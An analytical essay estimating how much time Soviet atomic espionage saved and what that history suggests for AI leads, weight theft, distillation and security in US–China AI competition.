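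In the spring of 1945, Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. Kurchatov later said that it had saved a year in building the experimental reactor. Ord estimates that the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium. If Kurchatov was right, this one lucky find saved about as much time as the lowest estimates for all the spies together, although a year saved on an experimental reactor need not mean a year saved on the bomb.

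Production also went badly. Holloway says the Soviets had to close their first plutonium production reactor for a year and got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. These troubles help explain why Kurchatov missed his 1947 target by two years despite having the American design. The spies could not help much with production. Fuchs seems to have known little about making plutonium, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's 2021 review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noticed the same gap, which is partly why it ranked Pontecorvo, a reactor specialist, as the second most damaging of the four spies it ranked.

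The workforce was divided similarly. Of the at least 600,000 people on the project in 1951, about half mined or prospected for uranium and over 200,000 worked in construction. The remaining 100,000 or so staffed the enrichment plants, the plutonium plants and the weapons laboratory.

The example below, which uses invented dates, shows why this matters. A country can test a plutonium bomb once it has both the plutonium and a working design, so the earliest possible test date depends on whichever comes later.

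| Case | Plutonium ready | Design ready | Bomb ready | Delay compared with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen design | mid-1949 | mid-1948 | mid-1949 | – |
| Home-made design, done quickly | mid-1949 | early 1949 | mid-1949 | none |
| Home-made design, done slowly | mid-1949 | mid-1951 | mid-1951 | two years |
| Home-made design, done quickly, but a late start on plutonium | mid-1951 | early 1949 | mid-1951 | two years |

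In the second case, the stolen design saves the designers a good deal of work but does not bring the test forward. It saves time only if the Soviets' own design would have been ready later than the plutonium. In the last case, which is the one Rhodes has in mind, the useful secret is how to get the material.

The Soviet Union probably had its bomb design ready before it had enough plutonium to build one. Khariton suggested that a plutonium shortage left the country with no bombs between its first test and its second, in 1951, so the first test must have used nearly all the plutonium the reactor had made. Nobody knows when a Soviet design developed without espionage would have been ready.

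The second Soviet test, in 1951, is of some help in estimating when the Soviet designers could have built a bomb without espionage. The bomb was their own design, much smaller than the American one they had copied and, according to Khariton, twice as powerful. Gordin gives its yield as 38 kilotons. But they already had one successful implosion behind them, which would tend to make 1951 too early an estimate, and they had put their own design aside for years to work on the copy, which would tend to make it too late.

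Without the spies, Soviet scientists would have discovered that plutonium does not work in a gun-type bomb only once they had enough reactor plutonium to measure, in 1947 at the earliest. That would have left them about two years to develop implosion before they had enough plutonium for a bomb. Los Alamos did all its wartime work in little more than two years, but with an extraordinary collection of experts.

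If the Soviets had failed to develop implosion, they could still have built a gun-type uranium bomb, which doesn't need it. Holloway thinks they would have built one first if they had been able to enrich the uranium in time. They had the uranium by 1951, which suggests that the implosion secret can't have saved them much more than two years. This also gives some support to Holloway's estimate that they would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, and it doesn't depend on guessing how clever the designers were. The two-year limit is not firm, however, because Fuchs had also helped with enrichment.

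Rhodes's argument avoids the problem of the design, because earlier knowledge of plutonium could have allowed the material to be produced sooner. But Kurchatov could do little with that knowledge in 1943. He had a small laboratory and hardly any uranium, and as late as May 1945 he and Beria were asking for only another 400 people. The 29 months gave him useful time to plan a reactor, but he couldn't start producing plutonium. An estimate of one to two years therefore seems more defensible than Khariton's upper figure of three.

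### What "without espionage" leaves in place

Estimates of the time saved differ partly because they assume different histories without espionage. The smallest change removes only the stolen papers. Hiroshima still proves that the bomb works, Stalin still orders a crash programme, and the Smyth Report still comes out. Gordin says that the report's censors allowed only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years. He also argues that most of what the Soviets needed was public, including how many plants to build and in what order the processes ran. Any time the Soviets saved by reading the report was due to the American government's openness rather than to espionage.

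Espionage may also have saved time by helping to start the wartime project. Intelligence helped persuade Stalin to begin it in 1942, and Kurchatov was reluctant to lead it because he doubted that it could help win the war. If no intelligence had reached Moscow, the crash programme of August 1945 might have had to begin without an established laboratory or reactor plans. In that case, espionage saved more time than is estimated by comparing only bomb designs.

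Removing Hiroshima too would make the question almost unanswerable, since it was the bombing that led Stalin to order the crash programme.

### Britain and the later nuclear powers

Britain is a useful comparison because, unlike the Soviet Union, it had more than documents. Its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, including at Los Alamos, and they brought home tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing a job and that is hard to convey in documents. Even with these veterans building its bomb, Britain did not test one until 1952, seven years after the United States and three years after the Soviet Union.

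The comparison with Britain is imperfect because no British government could have put the bomb ahead of civilian needs as Stalin did. It shows that knowing how to make a bomb was not enough, but not that the knowledge was worthless. France and China were slower still, testing in 1960 and 1964. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project's three and a half years, even though all the later ones knew from the start that it could be done. Shapin concludes that the ability to make fissile material drove the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever the value of design secrets.

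### How much of the lead the spies took away

The American lead, measured between first tests, was about four years. Without espionage, it would have been four years plus the time the spies saved, and the share they removed is the time saved divided by that total. If they saved one year, they removed 20 per cent of the lead (one year out of five). Two years saved would be 33 per cent (two out of six), and three would be 43 per cent (three out of seven). The Joint Committee's minimum of 18 months gives 27 per cent. Even on Khariton's highest figure, the United States kept more than half of the lead it would otherwise have had, although Moscow had the complete design of the American bomb within months of the first test.

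### What a year or two was worth

The largest claim for the importance of those years is that the Korean War might have started later, or not at all, if the first Soviet test had come in 1951 or 1952. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes this partly to his belief that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter them. The claim could hold even if Gordin's doubts about the time saved are justified, because a design known to work spared the Soviets the risk of an unlucky failure and a much longer wait.

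There are good reasons to be cautious about this, even apart from the encouragement Stalin took from the communist victory in China. He had very little to deter anyone with. He is usually credited with five bombs at the end of 1950, though Khariton's recollection implies he had none. The Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's view that the test did not make Stalin feel secure. Stalin kept the test secret, and his government made misleading claims about it after Truman announced it. A leader relying on his bomb to frighten the Americans would have had more reason to advertise it. The Americans intervened anyway, which shows how little the bomb protected Stalin's ally, though not what Stalin had expected.

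Washington probably would not have used the extra time. The Federation of American Scientists (1994), which repeats an estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union about two years, observes that the West was not inclined to exploit its monopoly through risky expansion, much less a preventive war.

The effect on the hydrogen bomb is easier to trace. Its American supporters argued that the Soviets might already be ahead in developing it, since they had tested an atomic bomb so much earlier than expected. Truman approved the work on 31 January 1950. Beria asked for draft decrees on a Soviet hydrogen bomb as soon as the news came out, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Physicists in both countries were already studying the weapon, so a first Soviet atomic test in 1951 would not have prevented its development, but might have delayed both governments' decisions by a year or more.

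## What AI forecasters infer from the case, and where they disagree

Writers on the future of AI have looked to the Manhattan Project for evidence on how long a country or company that gets well ahead will have to make its systems safe before a rival catches up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern treaties or deterrence. Those that deal with leads and secrets draw different conclusions from much the same events.

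### Whether secrecy can hold a lead

Ord guesses that even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, key ideas would leak between two months and two years after researchers had them. He thinks safety research has to go on alongside the work of making AI systems more powerful. If developers instead waited to work out how to control the systems until just before they reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level ability at most intellectual work, he thinks rivals would be so close behind that there would be almost no time left to do it.

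He doesn't derive this range, but some dates in his history fit it. Moscow had a summary of the British MAUD report about two months after the report was completed. British physicists realized in early 1941 that plutonium could make a bomb, and Kurchatov learned of it about two years later, in March 1943. The Americans had worked it out in May 1940, so their secret lasted nearly three years.

Ord's argument is weakest where he infers that leaked ideas will leave rivals nearly level. The Soviets had the American bomb design within months of the first test but still needed almost four years to test a copy, largely because they had no plutonium. A leak brings a rival close only if the rival lacks ideas rather than materials or other resources. Ord concedes that Soviet spying had unusual advantages, such as communist sympathisers in universities, though he suspects that a belief in open technology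 could play a similar role in AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more hopeful about secrecy in Situational Awareness (2024), a series of essays on the race to AGI. He wants to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that let a laboratory train better models with the same computing power). He thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, and that the government could vet and monitor them. He points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

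With security of this kind, Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could keep a lead of one to two years and use perhaps six months of it for safety. Without it, he expects a lead of a month or two at best, and a race too close for caution. He estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold every year. At that rate, a two-year lead in secret methods is equivalent to having ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times as much. He estimates the effect of American chip export controls at only about threefold.

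Los Alamos is an awkward precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan because Fuchs was one of the few cleared people who needed to know nearly everything. Aschenbrenner wants much closer monitoring than Fuchs faced. That might catch such a person, but it would not make him less useful to a rival.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the value of spying depends on what gives the leader its edge. According to the scaling hypothesis, existing methods will produce transformative AI once models are large enough. If that is true, a spy has no equivalent of the implosion design to steal, because the rival mainly lacks computing power and money. If progress depends on a few new ideas, spying matters much more. The leader's edge could also come from something between these extremes. Ten thousand pages of documents could convey a lot of engineering detail, but not tacit knowledge such as a researcher's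 sense of which problems are worth pursuing.

### Fermi's unpublished measurement

Aschenbrenner's own example of successful secrecy predates the Manhattan Project. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was very scarce. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, a physicist at Columbia University, measured graphite and found it promising. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. In Aschenbrenner's account, the Germans had no American measurement to correct Bothe's, so they turned to heavy water, which doomed their bomb programme.

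Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and found this story mostly wrong. A moderator should absorb as few neutrons as possible. Bothe measured an absorption of 9.2 millibarns for German graphite and attributed 7.5 of this to the carbon itself, just under the limit of 7.8 that a colleague had calculated for a working reactor. Using modern data, Park and colleagues put the same graphite at 7.7 and pure carbon at about 3.2. Bothe's measurement of the graphite was therefore only about a fifth too high. His main mistake was to attribute absorption by traces of boron to the carbon.

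But German scientists found the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, measured about seven parts per million in April 1941. When the army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it acknowledged the boron in Bothe's sample but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Fermi's figure was also not very reliable. The 3.0 millibarns he reported for carbon in April 1940 was probably wrong because of experimental errors, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

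Germany did lack the right raw material. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, and imports of that coke from the United States had stopped in January 1940. German steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind. The Americans found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Even then, they needed the highest wartime priority to get enough graphite made for the first reactor, which Fermi started in December 1942. By that time, the German army had handed its project to a civilian ministry because the project would not help win the war soon.

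Another problem with the story is that, according to Ord's history, Soviet physicists published good figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and apparently nobody in Germany noticed. A paper by someone as famous as Fermi might have made the Germans look harder for pure carbon in 1941, but it would not have given them the coke to make it.

Plutonium would have been a better example for Aschenbrenner. Szilard also talked a colleague out of publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb, and Soviet physicists learned of it only years later, from spies. But the Germans had the same idea by July 1940, within two months of the Americans, so secrecy hardly kept it from them.

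### Misjudging the rival

Germany's lack of interest also supports a warning against racing a rival that isn't competing. American scientists had pressed Roosevelt for a bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first. The German army gave up its sponsorship of nuclear research before Groves took charge of the American project, so the United States spent nearly all of the project's money racing a competitor that had dropped out. A government that starts a crash AI programme on a similar misreading would bring forward a dangerous technology for no good reason, and might find it hard to stop. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter.

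After the war, American forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted that the Soviet bomb would arrive years later than it did. Gordin points out that their job was easier than that of today's AGI forecasters, because they had only one serious rival to watch and already knew how to build the weapon. Institutional interests still affected their estimates. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favoured an early date for the Soviet one, and the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured a late date. AI forecasters must now deal with several companies' secrets.

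Together, the two mistakes are a reason to find out more about a rival's actual programme rather than assume that rivals are generally ahead or behind.

### Weights, bomb designs and chips

Stolen model weights are much closer to a finished product than a stolen bomb design, which did not give the Soviets any plutonium. Aschenbrenner compares stealing weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The weights can take up terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

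| What the rival gets | Nearest counterpart in the 1940s | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished bomb, with free copies | Chips and electricity to run the model, and methods for building a better one |
| Algorithmic secrets | The plutonium route or the implosion design | Chips, data and skilled people to train a model |
| Answers from a model on public sale | None | A model of its own and the chips to train it |

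Stealing a model's weights could reduce the lead in one capability to almost nothing, which stealing a bomb design never did. The thief might still be behind on the next capability. Aschenbrenner accepts that the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have been of little use to China without the methods used to develop it. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research, because the thief could use it to develop later models.

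Even with a stolen model, a thief could run only as many copies as their chips allowed. Hatz describes several proposals to restrict the supply of advanced chips, which they treat as the counterpart of fissile material. Groves's near-monopoly of known uranium slowed the Soviets, but uranium turned out to be plentiful and they found their own. Chips may be easier to control because only a few factories can make the best ones, though smugglers can carry them across a border. Aschenbrenner doubts that an advantage in computing power will last, since he thinks China may be able to build power stations and data centres faster than the United States.

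*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on materials and information work best together, arguing that the uranium monopoly would have been more effective if spies had not told the Soviets about plutonium. Ord's figures cast doubt on that historical claim. A uranium-235 bomb took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, while the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to make several bombs. Plutonium saved the Soviets a great deal of enrichment, but not much ore. The argument for combining the two kinds of control is more convincing for AI, where better methods directly reduce the number of chips a rival needs.

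### Guarding one project or several

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their AGI efforts into a single project, as they did with the bomb. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that this would make theft less likely. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government help, but it would also attract stronger attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought concludes that the effect on security is unclear, but leans against a merger because it would concentrate power.

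The Manhattan Project supports the worry that such a project would attract attacks, since the bomb was a leading priority for Soviet spies in America. An equivalent AI project could be harder to guard. AI Frontiers describes five security levels drawn up by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. The highest must withstand an attack by an intelligence agency with more than 1,000 people working on it, who might recruit staff, tamper with hardware or measure a building's electromagnetic emissions. By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so strict background checks could exclude many of the people the project most needed. Groves faced the same problem because some of the people he needed were communist sympathisers.

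Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that most staff would not need to read the weights and could work under looser rules. Limiting access in this way would help protect the weights, but it would do less to protect algorithmic secrets, which researchers carry in their heads.

### Learning from a rival without spies

Hiroshima revealed little beyond the fact that an atomic bomb would work, but an AI company reveals much more whenever it sells access to a model. A rival can ask the model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and not in itself illegal.

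Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated methods to train on American models' output, which could weaken the effect of chip restrictions. An earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, described in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers also training on output from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

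An AI project that released nothing would be safe from distillation, because rivals could not train their own models on its outputs. It would also have no customers, which a government might accept but a company could not for long. The Manhattan Project is therefore a poor guide to how long today's commercial laboratories can stay ahead, and a somewhat better guide to how long a secret government project could.

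The measured gap between American and Chinese models is now small. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting Chinese progress, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg found.

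These percentages compare performance and cannot simply be converted into months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate in months by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, for Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Gordin's complaint about vague forecasts applies here too, because the gaps in test scores, between released models and between laboratories' best private models could all differ.

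In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that, with poor security, American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. A narrow gap between the two countries in 2026 fits that prediction, but it would also fit if Chinese researchers had worked out the methods themselves or learned them by distillation, so it does not show that his explanation is right.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would be if American companies deliberately slowed their work to gain time for safety. They separate what China can do with its own chips, data and people from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models as tools. An American slowdown would slow China as well if Chinese progress depends heavily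 on American models, but China would soon catch up if its progress is mostly home-grown. The Soviet bomb programme relied on both domestic work and information stolen from the Manhattan Project.

### Whether months now matter more than years did

Aschenbrenner thinks even a four-month lead could be decisive, because AI systems may soon do most AI research and greatly speed it up. If they made research ten times faster, to use a hypothetical figure, a four-month lead would amount to 40 months of progress at the old pace, nearly as long as the four-year atomic monopoly.

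Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, considered the same possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He collected the lags between countries in several technological races, and Ord gives a version of his table. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States with the fission bomb and one year behind with both the fusion bomb and the intercontinental missile. (The fusion gap is three years counting only the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1955.) A lead of a year or more is long enough for the leader to finish first if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks or months. If that transition takes many years, several projects will probably make it at the same time.

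There are good objections to treating a faster pace as a longer lead. AI researchers still have to test their ideas on computers, so a shortage of chips could hold the speed-up well below tenfold. A follower that reached the same point four months later would get its own speed-up. And a better model does not immediately give a country more weapons or a stronger economy. During its atomic monopoly, the United States had few bombs and won few concessions from Stalin.

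The argument is also less reassuring about safety than about power. Forethought describes how a leader could use its lead to pause between human-level and superhuman AI. Automated researchers could do a lot of safety work in four months, but officials would have only the same four months to judge that work and negotiate with other governments.

Not everyone is sure that a longer lead makes things safer. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's progress and are nearly level. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a hostile competitor that is far behind may take greater risks, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Hostility increases the danger in both models, and spying tends to increase hostility.

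### Taking the 1940s share from a 12-month lead

Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union imply that it removed 20 to 43 per cent of the lead the United States would otherwise have had. If espionage removed the same share of a 12-month AI lead, about 7 to 10 months would remain. That would fall between the two leads Aschenbrenner discusses, one of one to two months and the other of one to two years.

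The share of the American lead that espionage erased is a weak basis for forecasting how much of an AI lead theft would erase. Espionage did not erase more partly because a shortage of fissile material held the Soviets back regardless of what they stole. A rival that already had enough chips could use stolen model weights almost at once, eliminating the whole lead in that capability, while a rival without enough chips might gain less than the Soviets did.

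Stolen information may also save a fixed amount of time instead of a fixed share of development time. Saving even one year, the low end of the usual estimates for Soviet espionage in the 1940s, would eliminate a 12-month lead.

Forecasters can also easily subtract the loss twice by applying these percentages to the measured gap between American and Chinese models, which already includes the effects of spying and distillation. The percentages apply to the lead the United States would have had without espionage. If the measured gap were 12 months, and leaks had already reduced the lead by the same share as in the 1940s, the lead without them would have been 15 to 21 months.
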